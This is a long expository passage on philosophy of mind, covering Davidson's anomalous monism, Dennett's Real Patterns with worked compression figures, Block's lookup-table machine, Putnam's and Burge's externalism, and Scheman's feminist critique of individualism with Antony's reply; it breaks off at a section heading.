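Suppose that Ann's noticing a smell of burning causes her hand to move. A strict law must cover the two events. By the third premise, that law cannot use mental terms such as "noticing", and Davidson thought that only physical theory could supply laws without exceptions. So Ann's noticing the smell must have a physical description, which for Davidson makes it a physical event. The same reasoning applies to every mental event that causes or results from a physical one. Davidson suspected that all mental events are causally connected to physical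 ones, at least through other mental events, in which case every mental event is physical.

He called the position *anomalous monism*, "monism" because there is only one sort of event and "anomalous" because no strict laws connect the mental with the physical. Lepore and Ludwig describe it as a token identity theory derived from the denial of such laws. This was surprising because both supporters and critics of identity theories had mostly assumed that the evidence for them would have to be laws linking kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Davidson also accepted that the mental supervenes on the physical.

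Davidson based his support for the third premise on how interpretation works. Someone working out what Ann thinks has to ask what it would be reasonable for her to think, given everything else she thinks. Physicists don't have to ask this about the things they study. People can rely on a generalization such as "betrayed friends get angry", but they cannot make it exact by adding more conditions in everyday terms, because Ann's reaction also depends on countless things outside psychology. Davidson admitted that he had simply assumed the other two premises. The premise about strict laws is easier to doubt, since people often identify causes without any evidence of an exceptionless law behind them.

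The philosopher Jaegwon Kim and others objected that anomalous monism leaves mental features with no causal role. If only a physical law covers Ann's noticing and her hand movement, then only the physical features of the noticing seem to matter to what it causes. Davidson replied that causes are events, not features or descriptions of events, and that the noticing *is* the physical event. Many philosophers think this doesn't answer the objection, because we can still ask which features of an event matter to its effect. If a soprano shatters a glass by singing the word "love", it is reasonable to ask whether the pitch or the meaning mattered.

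Davidson thus combined interpretation with particulars. On his view, Ann's noticing the smell counts as mental because people can describe it as part of a reasonable person's life, but what they describe is a single physical event. Scheman later attacked this combination. Davidson's argument gives insulationists only limited support, because it is about events, and he wrote that it is "silent" about states if these are something different. Ann's month of anger is not obviously an event, and her belief that Ben broke his word is even less like one. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* draws together his scattered remarks on belief, in which he advises us not to think of beliefs as entities and treats them as "constructs" of our theories of interpretation and action. Each of Ann's noticings and decisions would then be a particular, but the anger that makes sense of them might not be.

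The argument also doesn't establish where a mental event begins and ends. Davidson pointed out that we can know a mental event is identical with *some* physical event without knowing which. His test for being mental is broad enough to include the collision of two distant stars, if someone can pick it out as the one that happened just when Jones noticed a pencil rolling across his desk. Davidson accepted this because including more events could only strengthen the claim that all mental events are physical.

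### The intentional stance

Dennett often explained his view with a chess-playing computer, and described three ways to predict its next move. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) quotes these passages at length. From the *physical stance*, we trace the electrical currents through the machine, which would work in principle but take far too long. From the *design stance*, we rely on our knowledge of the program and assume that nothing breaks. From the *intentional stance*, we assume that the computer has information about the board and wants to win, and work out the best move. Dennett calls anything we can usefully predict in this last way an *intentional system*.

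An interpreter using the stance ascribes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. The interpreter then predicts that the system will do what is rational given both. This requires no view about how the system works inside. Dennett imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both behave like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally uses a quite different method to get from the same inputs to the same actions. Sally's delays and slips may not match Mary's, but ascribing the same beliefs and desires works equally well for predicting what all three will do.

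Dennett compared beliefs to centers of gravity, which are mathematical points that no one will find by cutting an object open. Some critics told him that centers of gravity are useful fictions, others that they are perfectly real, and each side thought this was an objection to his view of belief. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responded by describing a less useful point, "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he had ever lost. It is as well defined as a center of gravity, but centers of gravity help people describe real forces and make predictions. The paper then uses pictures made of dots to explain what makes some ways of describing the world better than others.

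### Nine hundred dots

Each of Dennett's pictures contains ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so the picture starts as five black squares separated by white gaps. A program then changes some dots at random. With 1% of the dots wrong, the squares are almost perfect. With 25% wrong, they are speckled but easy to see. With 50% wrong, they disappear, since each dot is as likely to be the wrong color as the right one.

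One way to send someone such a picture is to report the color of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes or no). Dennett calls this the bit map. Another way is to describe the squares and list the exceptions. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map. This follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, which says that a series is random if nothing much shorter than the series can specify it.

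Dennett gives no totals, but they can be calculated. Suppose it takes 50 bits to describe the squares. Locating each wrong dot among the 900 takes ten bits, because nine bits can distinguish only 512 dots. With 1% error there are nine wrong dots, so the whole description takes 50 + 9 × 10 = 140 bits.

A list of positions is wasteful when there are many errors. The sender could instead go through the picture marking each dot "right" or "wrong", and then compress that string of marks. If each dot has the same chance *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the shortest possible coding of the errors takes on average about

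900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

The table adds the 50 bits for the squares to both ways of recording the errors.

| Share of dots wrong | Number wrong | Squares plus list of positions | Squares plus shortest coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 140 bits | 123 bits |
| 10% | 90 | 950 bits | 472 bits |
| 25% | 225 | 2,300 bits | 780 bits |
| 50% | 450 | 4,550 bits | 950 bits |

If the errors are recorded as a list of positions, using the pattern stops saving bits at 85 wrong dots, or just over 9%. With the shortest coding of the errors, it still saves 120 bits at 25% error and stops saving any at about 36%, though the exact point depends on the 50 bits assumed for the squares. At 50% error no coding helps, because recording the errors takes as many bits as recording the picture.

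Dennett's example of a short description is a list of exceptions to the pattern. By that method, the squares would not count as real even in a picture where anyone can see them. His definition avoids this result because it requires only that a shorter description exist, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

### Drawing the edges of a pattern

If beliefs and emotions are patterns like these, they can be real and still come in degrees. Describing the picture as squares saves 777 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong and 120 when 25% are. In the noisiest of Dennett's pictures where the squares are still visible, 33% of the dots are wrong and the saving is only about 25 bits. In the same way, "Ann is angry with Ben" may sum up nearly everything she does in the first week, much less of it in the third, and very little by the fifth, when she laughs at his joke. At some point the description is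 no longer worth using, but no event inside Ann has to mark that point.

People can also count patterns, as Dennett showed with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on its grid is either on or off. At the next step, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbors are on, stay as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise be off. Some groups of five cells, called gliders, change shape and return to their original shape after four steps, a little further along the grid. Although no cell moves, anyone watching soon talks of one glider crossing the screen, and of one fewer glider after another configuration, called an "eater", has destroyed it. Thinking in terms of gliders lets people predict well with far less effort than applying the rule to every cell, though the predictions can fail when stray debris gets in the way. So someone who thinks that Ann's anger is only a pattern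 can still say she has one anger and not two.

Fodor held that everyday psychology works because inner sentences form a clean pattern in the brain, while slips of attention and the like add noise to the behavior. Dennett's program had likewise printed perfect squares first and then spoiled some dots. Dennett showed that similar pictures can also come from a process that starts without sharp edges. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five positions and thinned out gradually between them. He then repeatedly placed a small window at random on the picture and gave all the dots in it the color of the majority, which produced fairly sharp edges.

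Dennett and Paul Churchland thought that language has the same effect on minds. Ann's brain activity may vary continuously along many dimensions, but she has to answer her sister in words, and "angry" and "disappointed" are separate words. Her answer makes her state look more definite than it was. Dennett's pictures show only that sharp edges *can* arise this way. Whether beliefs get their edges from words or from inner sentences depends on the brain, and he accepted that Fodor might turn out to be right.

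Two observers can also draw a pattern's boundaries differently. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot using the simple squares and expects to lose about a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as random error, so he loses only 5% of his bets, but his calculations take much longer. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place more bets. Brown's pattern is at least more accurate in this case.

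With people, two interpretations may differ without either being better. Dennett imagined that Brown and Jones each have a detailed account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. They usually make the same predictions. When they differ, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones, and neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account. They may even disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett argued that if Brown is right about this, it need not show that he understood her better all along. Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. There would then be "two different, but equally real, patterns", and no deeper fact to decide between them.

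Dennett disagreed with Davidson here. Fahrenheit and Celsius never lead to different predictions about the weather, so the comparison with thermometers does not fit Brown and Jones, whose predictions can differ. If Dennett is right, the answers to some questions about where Ann's anger stops and her disappointment begins depend on which successful description one adopts. But he gave no example of a real person for whom two such accounts remained equally successful for long. In ordinary life, one interpreter usually learns something that the other then has to accept.

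### People who get things wrong

If interpreting people requires assuming that they are rational, irrational people should be hard to interpret. A boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change. On the assumption of perfect rationality, the boy must either believe that a quarter is worth 23 cents or be trying to cheat. Stich, like most people, first thinks that the boy is not yet good at sums. In another of Stich's examples, a safety engineer called Oscar fails to halt an operation that leads to an explosion. His data logically implied the danger, but the theorem needed to show this was not proved until six months later. A board of inquiry should obviously excuse him, even though a perfectly rational system would have known of the danger, because it believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

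Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. The first, which Stich calls the hard line, is that when someone's reasoning breaks down, no coherent description in terms of beliefs is possible, and we must turn to the design or physical stance. The boy at the stand is a good counterexample, because it is easy to say what he believes and where his arithmetic went wrong. The second, softer reply is that people also use what they have learned about common failings, but add it to a basic framework of rationality. "Real Patterns" makes this easier to accept, since it allows a pattern to be real even when a fair share of the data does not fit it. Still, someone who knows that the boy forgets to carry the one can predict which mistakes he will make, and treating those mistakes as noise would discard that knowledge.

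Stich proposed that we measure other people against ourselves, not against an ideal. When we say that Oscar believes something, we mean that he is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it. This explains why we have trouble working out what people believe when their mistakes are very strange, but not when they are familiar. Stich took these states to be causes inside people, so he thought there would be no beliefs if the brain turned out not to be organized in the right way.

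Davidson did not require perfect rationality, and a wrong sum is no problem for his view, but he was puzzled by the person who seems to believe something and its opposite at once. Marcia Cavell's introduction to the posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004) sets out his answer. A person can accept each of two contradictory claims separately, in parts of the mind that are not fully connected, without accepting the contradiction itself. For example, Ann may half know that she is angry and also believe that she is not. Her wish not to seem petty could cause the second belief without being evidence for it. An interpreter can make sense of her only by dividing her mind into partly independent groups of beliefs, desires and memories. Davidson used these divisions to explain a failure of reasoning and did not try to match them to parts of the brain.

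### A machine that looks up its answers

Both Davidson and Dennett made the observable life of a creature more important than its inner workings. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that no pattern of behavior is enough to make a system intelligent. He began with Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. But a judge may be gullible, and in the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program charmed some of its users by picking out words such as "father" to imitate a psychiatrist. So Block considered a stricter standard, on which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to *whatever* anyone might type.

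Block argued that even this standard fails. He imagined programmers who write out every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour and store them all in a machine. After each remark the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its replies would be as good as a person's, but all the intelligence in them would be the programmers'. Block was happy to call Martians intelligent if they reached their conclusions by methods different from ours, but he denied that the machine was intelligent because it does nothing that deserves to be called working out an answer.

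No one could build Block's machine. If the judge had only a thousand possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns would give 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different paths through the table, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett relied on this growth in his reply in the 1980s. He argued that a system that really converses without limit must have a far more efficient way of producing its replies, so in the actual world such conversation is good evidence of thought. This is a fair defense of the evidence, but it does not answer Block's question about what thought *is*, and if the machine did exist, we could predict its replies very well from the intentional stance. Stich noticed that Dennett made a related concession. Dennett agreed that if some "people" turned out to be puppets under the remote control of Martians, we would have to reconsider whether they were believers, although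 their behavior would be as predictable as ever. This suggests that Dennett, too, thinks what happens inside matters.

Others have tried to answer Block without appealing to the machine's inner process. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends the claim that the machine's use of language shows it to lack intelligence. Davidson's objection to Turing's test, though it doesn't refer to Block's machine, suggests one way this could be so. He wrote that the test "does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". The typed answers show at most that the machine puts words together correctly. To learn whether it means anything by "rain", an interpreter would have to see what in a shared world causes it to use the word, and Block's machine has never had any contact with rain.

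This reply applies to the machine as Block described it, but an even larger table could match responses to camera images, and then rain would help cause the machine to produce the word. Davidson would also ask about the machine's past, because he thought meaning something requires a history of dealing with objects and other speakers. Philosophers have returned to this requirement in debates about chatbots.

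### Do minds depend on onlookers?

If being angry is being correctly interpretable as angry, Ann's mind may seem to depend absurdly on other people. A hermit would stop having beliefs when the last visitor left. The visitors' beliefs would need further interpreters, whose beliefs would need interpreters too, and so on without end.

Davidson's view does not have this consequence, because it requires only that an interpretation be possible. Similarly, sugar is soluble even if it never gets wet. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* quotes his claim that what a fully informed interpreter *could* learn about what a speaker means or believes is "all there is to learn". On this view, the hermit still has his beliefs, and Ann is still angry when she hides it from everyone she knows.

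Dennett has a similar answer. If someone converted one of his speckled pictures into a string of letters and digits, no human reader would notice the squares, but the shorter description would still exist. He also had to distinguish his view from Richard Rorty's. Rorty, an American philosopher, doubted that the success of everyday psychology needs to be explained by a real pattern. Perhaps people who use it merely encourage one another, as believers in astrology do. Dennett answered that no one has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see, "but only by selling the patterns to others". We can check whether Ann hangs up on Ben, and people who think she is angry will predict this better than people who consult her star sign.

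A more serious form of the worry is about interpreters' standards. Interpreters rely on their own sense of what is true and reasonable, so their description of someone's mind may seem to reflect their own minds as well. According to Cavell, Davidson thought this would make the description subjective only if we had some other idea of what beliefs are really like to compare it with. Fodor had such an idea, because he thought beliefs are sentences in the brain. Davidson's answer is therefore convincing only to someone who has already rejected Fodor's view for other reasons.

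Davidson eventually made thought depend on other people, though not on their watching. He argued that to believe anything, a creature must understand that it could be mistaken, and that only creatures who communicate with others can gain this understanding. Ann could be alone on an island for years and remain angry with Ben, but a creature that had never communicated with anyone would have no beliefs, however cleverly it found food and avoided danger. In 1987 Davidson accepted that an exact copy of himself, produced by lightning striking a swamp, would at first have no thoughts, because it would have no past. By the same reasoning, the copy of Ann on the empty planet would not be angry. Davidson thus gave up insulationism's claim of independence for beliefs and emotions, but he still treated mental events as physical particulars. His view also commits him to saying that two people can be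 alike in every cell and do the same things when only one of them is thinking.

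## Scheman's first argument and Antony's reply, 1975 to 1995

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge started a debate about whether what people think depends on things outside them. Davidson's swamp creature was a late contribution to it. Ann's anger is anger with Ben only because of her history with him, but Naomi Scheman also asked whether any one state inside Ann *is* her anger.

### Water on two planets

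As people ordinarily use the word, a man cannot be jealous of a rival who does not exist. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, used this example against an assumption he called *methodological solipsism* and found in nearly all traditional philosophy of mind. On this assumption, no true psychological state requires the existence of any individual except the person in it. To keep the assumption, a philosopher would have to redefine jealousy so that people could be jealous of their own hallucinations. Putnam called states that fit the assumption *narrow* and states like ordinary jealousy *wide*. Ann's anger with Ben is wide, since it requires Ben to exist.

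Putnam's Twin Earth example extends the point from people to substances. Twin Earth is a planet whose lakes are filled with a liquid that tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different, long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth could then have matched in appearance, feelings and every word they said to themselves. But Oscar₁'s "water" referred to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, because each used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the stuff in his own lakes.

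If the reference of a word depended only on the speaker's narrow state *s*, there would be a function *f* such that

reference = f(s).

A function gives one result for each input. The Oscars share the input but refer to different liquids, so no function of that input alone can determine what they refer to. The speaker's surroundings must also make a difference.

Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar₁ could not have an exact double on a planet without water. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this difficulty. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of an elm was exactly the same as his idea of a beech, but his word "elm" referred only to elms, as everyone else's did. On a planet where people had switched the two words, his double would use "elm" to refer to beeches.

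In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Davidson thought the water example might not be enough by itself, since someone could insist that "water" applies to any liquid similar enough to drink, swim in and sail on. He accepted Putnam's conclusion for the more general reason that words get their meaning, directly or indirectly, from the things that cause people to use them.

### Arthritis in the thigh

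Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, kept the substances the same and changed only how other people use a word. In the first of his example's three steps, a patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so it cannot occur in the thigh. The patient is surprised, gives up the idea and asks what might be wrong instead.

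Burge then imagines the same man living in a different community. From birth until he tells the doctor of his fear, everything in his body happens just as before, and he has the same pains and hears and says the same sounds. But in this community, doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or that his father had arthritis. He believes something else, which may well be true. This difference in belief does not depend on the doctor's reply, since, as Burge points out, the man could have dropped dead as soon as he had spoken.

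Davidson doubted this example. Until recently, he wrote, he had believed that only inflammation caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis. He imagined that he and Arthur, a friend who knows better, each told Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's view, they express the same belief. But if Smith told a doctor trying to diagnose Carl by telephone that Davidson believes Carl has arthritis, the doctor might be misled about what Davidson had in mind, unless Smith added that Davidson thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits. Davidson took this to show that the simple report was not quite right, because what someone believes about Carl depends on what else that person believes about arthritis. Burge could answer that a true report can still mislead. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, contends that Burge's argument establishes far less than its supporters believe,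 whether internalist or externalist.

Even if both examples succeed, their conclusion is about what makes a thought the thought it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* calls Burge's version of externalism *anti-individualism*. The abstract of *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014) describes it in terms of how to individuate mental *kinds*. A theory of kinds could be true whether or not each instance is a separate item in someone's head. Putnam summed up his own conclusion by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head", but a review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading. According to the review, the content of a thought is in the head, although things outside help determine which content it is.

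### Sunburn and divorce

Burge did think that his example made trouble for token identity. His argument, which Davidson quotes, runs as follows:

1. The patient's thought could not have had a different content and still been the very same event.
2. Any physical event in the patient could have happened just as it did in the other community, where his thought would have had a different content.
3. So his thought is not the same event as any physical event in him.

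Burge claimed only that denying the first premise would be very implausible, not that he had proved it. Davidson thought denying it would be absurd, but he rejected the conclusion. He compared thoughts with sunburn. Nobody can be sunburned without a sun, but a sunburn is still a condition of the skin. Two people's skin might be in exactly the same state, one from lying on a beach and the other from sitting under a lamp, and only the first would be sunburned. The word "sunburn" gives the cause of the condition, but a doctor could describe the same condition without mentioning the sun. Similarly, Davidson's grandfather could have existed without Davidson, but no one could then have described him as Davidson's grandfather.

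This comparison does not fully answer Burge. Two sunbathers have two patches of skin, so we can easily call one a sunburn and not the other. Burge's patient is one man in two possible situations. Davidson therefore has to say that the brain event in the other community would have been a different event, however similar, because it would have had a different history, while Burge holds that it would have been the same event. Examining the patient's brain could not settle who is right, because the answer depends on which features of an event are essential to it, and philosophers disagree about that.

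The example does establish the more modest claim that a state can be inside a person even when its usual name mentions something outside. McGinn makes the general point in *Mental and Physical Events* that token identity implies nothing about what gives a physical event its mental properties. Those properties could depend on acts of God, human convention "or the color of your hair".

However, anyone can find the patch of red skin in a sunburn before asking what caused it. Being divorced also depends on things outside a person, but no condition in a divorced man's body is his divorce. An insulationist needs anger to be like sunburn, while Scheman thought it was more like being divorced.

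### Finding out that one has been angry

The contrast matters most when someone comes to see an anger she had not recognized. Scheman (1980), in *Anger and the politics of naming*, took such cases from consciousness-raising groups, where women met to compare their lives. Temporary Services' *Consciousness Raising* (2017) traces the practice to a meeting of New York Radical Women early in 1968. Anne Forer said there that she had only begun to think of women as an oppressed group, and that they needed to "raise our consciousness". The groups used their members' combined experience to work out how they were oppressed and who was responsible.

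Suppose a woman in one of these groups has for several years slept badly, wept after family visits and snapped at her husband about small things. She put this down to tiredness and felt guilty, since she thought she had nothing to complain about. Then she hears other women describe similar evenings. She begins to think that her household is run unfairly, comes to see that she has been angry for years, and tells the group so.

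On one reading, she has discovered anger that was in her all along. It caused her weeping and sharp remarks, but guilt kept her from recognizing it until the group removed that guilt. This reading explains why the weeping and the sharp remarks went together, and it fits her own description.

On the other reading, each of these feelings and acts was real, but there was no separate state of anger behind them. They come to count as anger when she and the others see them as responses to unfair treatment. She still learns something about herself, namely what the episodes have in common. That common feature depends partly on what people understand unfairness to be and what they think a wife may resent. The bibliographic summary of Scheman's essay refers to the "creation and discovery" of anger, and on this reading anger can be both created and discovered.

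On the other reading, she can still be right that she was angry before the group said so, because a later description can be true of an earlier time. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, although nobody could have known then that it would last for thirty years. But if the fighting had stopped in 1619, it would not be true that the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. The comparison therefore raises the awkward question of whether the woman would have been angry if she had never joined a group. Someone who believes in a hidden item can answer that she would have been. An interpretationist like Davidson can say so too, provided that an interpreter who knew enough *could* have understood her life in this way.

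The group could also be mistaken, since its members may expect to find anger and a newcomer may want to please them. If anger is a hidden inner state, they are wrong when she has no such state. If it is not, the facts of her life can still show that they are wrong. For example, if she wept just as often on holiday, when everyone shared the work, tiredness or illness might explain her weeping better than anger would.

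Talking to the group also changes her. She stops feeling guilty, begins to feel indignant and asks her husband to do the cooking. Everyone can agree that the group helped *cause* this new anger, just as a speech can make a crowd angry. Scheman needs the stronger claim that shared understanding is part of what *makes* the earlier episodes anger, and how she changed after joining is no evidence for that.

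Sylvia Burrow, writing about Sue Campbell's theory that emotions are communicative, observes that when people fail to express an emotion, their interpreters may be at fault. In Burrow's example, a woman's family may take her anger for bitterness. This helps explain why she might need a new audience before she could see that she was angry. But the example fits both the view that the family misread a separate inner state and the view that there was no such state, so Scheman needed an argument for preferring one of them.

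### The argument of 1983

Scheman's "Individualism and the Objects of Psychology" appeared in *Discovering Reality*, a collection of feminist philosophy edited by Harding and Hintikka (1983). She mentions Putnam and Burge in a note, but calls their arguments "very different" from hers. She argues against the assumption that a person's angers, beliefs and intentions are particular states that one could in theory identify, and that each enters into causal relations as a particular. She gives being five feet tall, having pneumonia and missing three teeth as examples of individualistic states. Being divorced, being a major general and being the most popular girl in the class are not individualistic, and Scheman thinks the same is true of being angry, being in love and believing that all eels come from the Sargasso Sea.

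Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. What people can observe in themselves when they are angry is a collection of feelings, thoughts and acts, and none of these is the anger itself.
2. To identify an anger, they therefore have to decide which of these items belong together and how to interpret them.
3. This is a question of meaning, and it concerns whether there is any one thing there as well as what to call it.
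4. Questions of meaning have no answer apart from a social setting.
5. So an anger is one thing only in relation to a social setting.

She does not extend this to sensations. An itch or a twinge is a definite event whatever society a person lives in, and the person can be directly aware of it. Place had drawn a similar line in 1956, when he identified sensations with brain processes but treated beliefs as dispositions. Scheman argues, following her reading of Wittgenstein, that philosophers are wrong to assume that anger and belief must be like either itches or bodily states that we cannot feel.

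The first premise is plausible for anger. Ann's anger has lasted a month, and her hot face when someone praises Ben is only part of it. The second premise is hard to deny as an account of how people identify an anger. An insulationist will object to the third premise, which moves from how people identify anger to whether there is one thing to identify. Doctors once had to decide which coughs, fevers and chest pains belonged together as pneumonia. They learned to do this from other doctors, but their patients' lungs were inflamed whatever anyone decided. Scheman herself counts pneumonia as an individualistic state, so she cannot hold that a need to group the symptoms always shows that the condition is social.

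She saw this gap. She wrote that an underlying causal mechanism, or even a single underlying state, might connect the feelings and acts. She did not believe this could be so, but said she did not intend to argue the point there. She wanted to explain why almost nobody had seen any need to argue for the assumption.

### Molecules, social classes and the inner life

Scheman considers two reasons people might give for the assumption. One is that physicalism seems to require it. If angers are physiological states, and physiologists assign such states to individual people, then each anger must be a state of one person. Many philosophers no longer expected to derive psychology's explanations from physics, but they still hoped to show that each mental state was a complex physical object, as each molecule is.

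Scheman replies that this kind of reduction works only if we can pick out the complex object in the terms of the lower-level science. We can pick out a molecule this way because the forces between its atoms hold it together and it affects other things as a unit. Social classes are arguably different. What makes people the working class, for example, is their place in an economic system, so listing them would not be enough to pick out the class. If psychology resembles economics in this way, any reduction of Ann's anger to physics would have to go through the whole social system in which it counts as anger. Scheman later developed this thought into her argument about physical particulars, using the example of an orchestra.

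The comparison with classes relies on the point in dispute. A class has many members spread over a country, while everything Ann feels takes place in one body, whose parts interact constantly. Those interactions might hold a state of anger together as chemical bonds hold a molecule together. Whether they do is partly a question for neuroscience.

The other reason is that people seem to know their own inner lives, and denying that there are particular inner states seems to leave this knowledge out. Scheman illustrates the force of this reason with W. V. O. Quine's thesis that there may be no fact about whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to undetached parts of rabbits. Some people can accept this as a limit on what we can know about others, but cannot believe it about their own words. Scheman grants that inner experience is real and important, and that much of it never shows in behavior.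 But she does not think this shows that anger is something people experience directly, as they experience an itch or suddenly notice music in a room.

### Liberal politics and mothers' sons

Scheman then offers two explanations of why the assumption appeals to people, which she says are not reasons for believing it. The first starts from liberal political theory. In the version she describes, individuals already have their own wants, abilities and pains, and a good society respects these while staying neutral about how people should live. To judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, one would like to know those wants independently of the society. If social arrangements help shape people's wants, we are "attempting to evaluate a system that is constructing the data". Scheman thinks we are in this position and cannot escape it. Liberals have a motive to deny this, and they can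 do so by believing that wants are simply there inside each person.

A liberal could try to do without such inner facts by letting each person decide what their feelings amount to. Scheman objects that this leaves no room for error. People can be confused or deceived about themselves, and they care about getting it right. If a person's choice settled the matter, she could call herself angry on Monday and contented on Tuesday, and nobody could criticize either description.

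The other explanation draws on *The Reproduction of Mothering* (1978) by the sociologist Nancy Chodorow and *The Mermaid and the Minotaur* (1976) by the psychologist Dorothy Dinnerstein. Both books are about what happens to children when women provide nearly all early care. In Chodorow's account, a boy learns who he is by learning that he is different from his mother, so he comes to value separateness and to guard it. A girl has no such sharp contrast, and her sense of herself stays more closely tied to other people. Scheman suggests that men brought up this way seem to fit the individualist picture, take it to be true of human beings in general, and see women as falling short of it. Women learn to accept the same standard, and the picture then supports the family arrangements that produced it.

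This is the weaker explanation. Scheman calls part of it speculative, because it implies that medieval serfs had weaker boundaries around the self than factory workers. She uses the psychology as a framework for telling a story about institutions and has "grave difficulties" with treating it as a causal account. Ryle and Wittgenstein both grew up as boys in patriarchal societies, yet they rejected the picture of inner states that she describes.

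Another gap in the argument is that Scheman connects the separateness of persons to the separateness of mental states only by analogy. Liberal theorists see society as made up of distinct individuals, and individualists about the mind see a person as made up of distinct states. The analogy is suggestive, but believing the first does not commit anyone to the second. A man might feel utterly distinct from everyone else and still have a mind that is one continuous stream.

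### Three definitions of individualism

The writers in this dispute use "individualism" in different senses. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary, Scheman's target is the view that mental states are intrinsic objects, which can be counted, and that they do not depend on context. The philosopher Louise Antony keeps only the claim about counting in her 1995 reply, *Is Psychological Individualism a Piece of Ideology?*, where individualism means that mental states are particulars that a theory can "quantify" over. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, gives the meaning that followed from Burge's work, that a person's psychological states supervene on that person's own physical states. This is a form of local supervenience, and it implies that inner factors alone determine what a person's thoughts are about.

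A psychological theory that quantified over angers might explain Ann's behavior by claiming that

∃x (x is an anger, Ann has x, and x made Ann hang up).

This means that at least one thing is an anger, belongs to Ann and made her hang up, so anyone who accepts the theory accepts that there are angers. The formula doesn't specify what makes something an anger, or what makes it one anger rather than two. A historian can also say that there was a divorce that made a king break with Rome, even though divorces exist only because of law and custom. States can therefore be individualistic in Antony's sense without being individualistic in the sense that Scheman's examples suggest.

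| Whose definition | What individualism says | Effect of Twin Earth and the arthritis case | Effect of Scheman's 1983 argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of Scheman | Mental states are intrinsic objects that do not depend on context | They count against independence, but not against inner objects | This is its main target |
| Antony | Mental states are particulars that psychological theories may quantify over | None | None, if particulars can depend on social practice for their unity |
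| Egan | A person's own physical states fix that person's psychological states | This is their main target | It counts against this too, since people with matching bodies in different societies could differ in whether they are angry |

A view can satisfy one definition without satisfying the other. Davidson treated mental events as particulars but denied that physical duplicates must think alike. Conversely, someone could hold that a person's brain fixes everything about their mind and still agree with Lewis that talk of separate beliefs may be a bogus plural.

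### Antony's reply

Antony concludes that Scheman's argument is flawed and that individualism is not a piece of patriarchal ideology. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of *Is Psychological Individualism a Piece of Ideology?*, her central point is that psychological states can be individuated and still be parts of a larger system, including a social one. A heart, for example, is a heart because of what it does for the rest of the body, but a surgeon can still hold it in one hand. If Ann's anger is similar, a psychologist could treat it as one state with its own causes and effects while agreeing that it would not be anger without the practices of trust that Ben violated.

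This is a good answer to anyone who infers directly from "anger depends on its social setting" to "angers are not particulars". But Scheman also holds that the scattered feelings and acts need the setting to make them one thing. A heart's muscle holds together without help from the rest of the body. To use the comparison against her, Antony needs a reason to think the parts of an anger hold together in a similar way.

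Antony also rejects the claim that individualism has no legitimate philosophical support. Scheman had written in 1983 that, to the best of her knowledge, there were no arguments for it. This was too strong, since Davidson had argued twenty years earlier that the difference between having a reason and acting on it is causal, and Fodor had published his case for inner sentences in 1975. Neither argument is conclusive, but both give people reasons, unrelated to their upbringing, for believing in particular inner states.

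Antony's most surprising conclusion is that individualism is "perfectly compatible with" feminist political theory and "may even be required by" it. The example of the woman in the consciousness-raising group suggests why. Feminists want to say that she was already angry when everyone around her called her tired or difficult, and that it was wrong to talk her out of it. This is easy to say if her anger was a real state that did not depend on what her neighbours thought. If shared understanding helps determine what she feels, and everyone in her town thinks wives have nothing to resent, it is less clear that she was angry. Criticism of whole societies faces a similar difficulty. Critics often say that an unjust society frustrates people's wishes or damages their capacities, and this is easier to defend if people have those wishes and capacities regardless of how their society understands them.

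A socially situated account can resolve part of this difficulty. Societies contain more than one way of understanding people, and a consciousness-raising group is itself a social setting. Its members can draw on ideas of fairness that the town already applies to other people, such as workers or brothers, and point out that they also fit the woman's life. The difficulty is greater for a society in which nobody has such ideas. An insulationist can say that women there might be angry without knowing it. Scheman could say that their suffering is real and bad, but it is less clear that she could call it anger.

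### Explaining a belief and judging it

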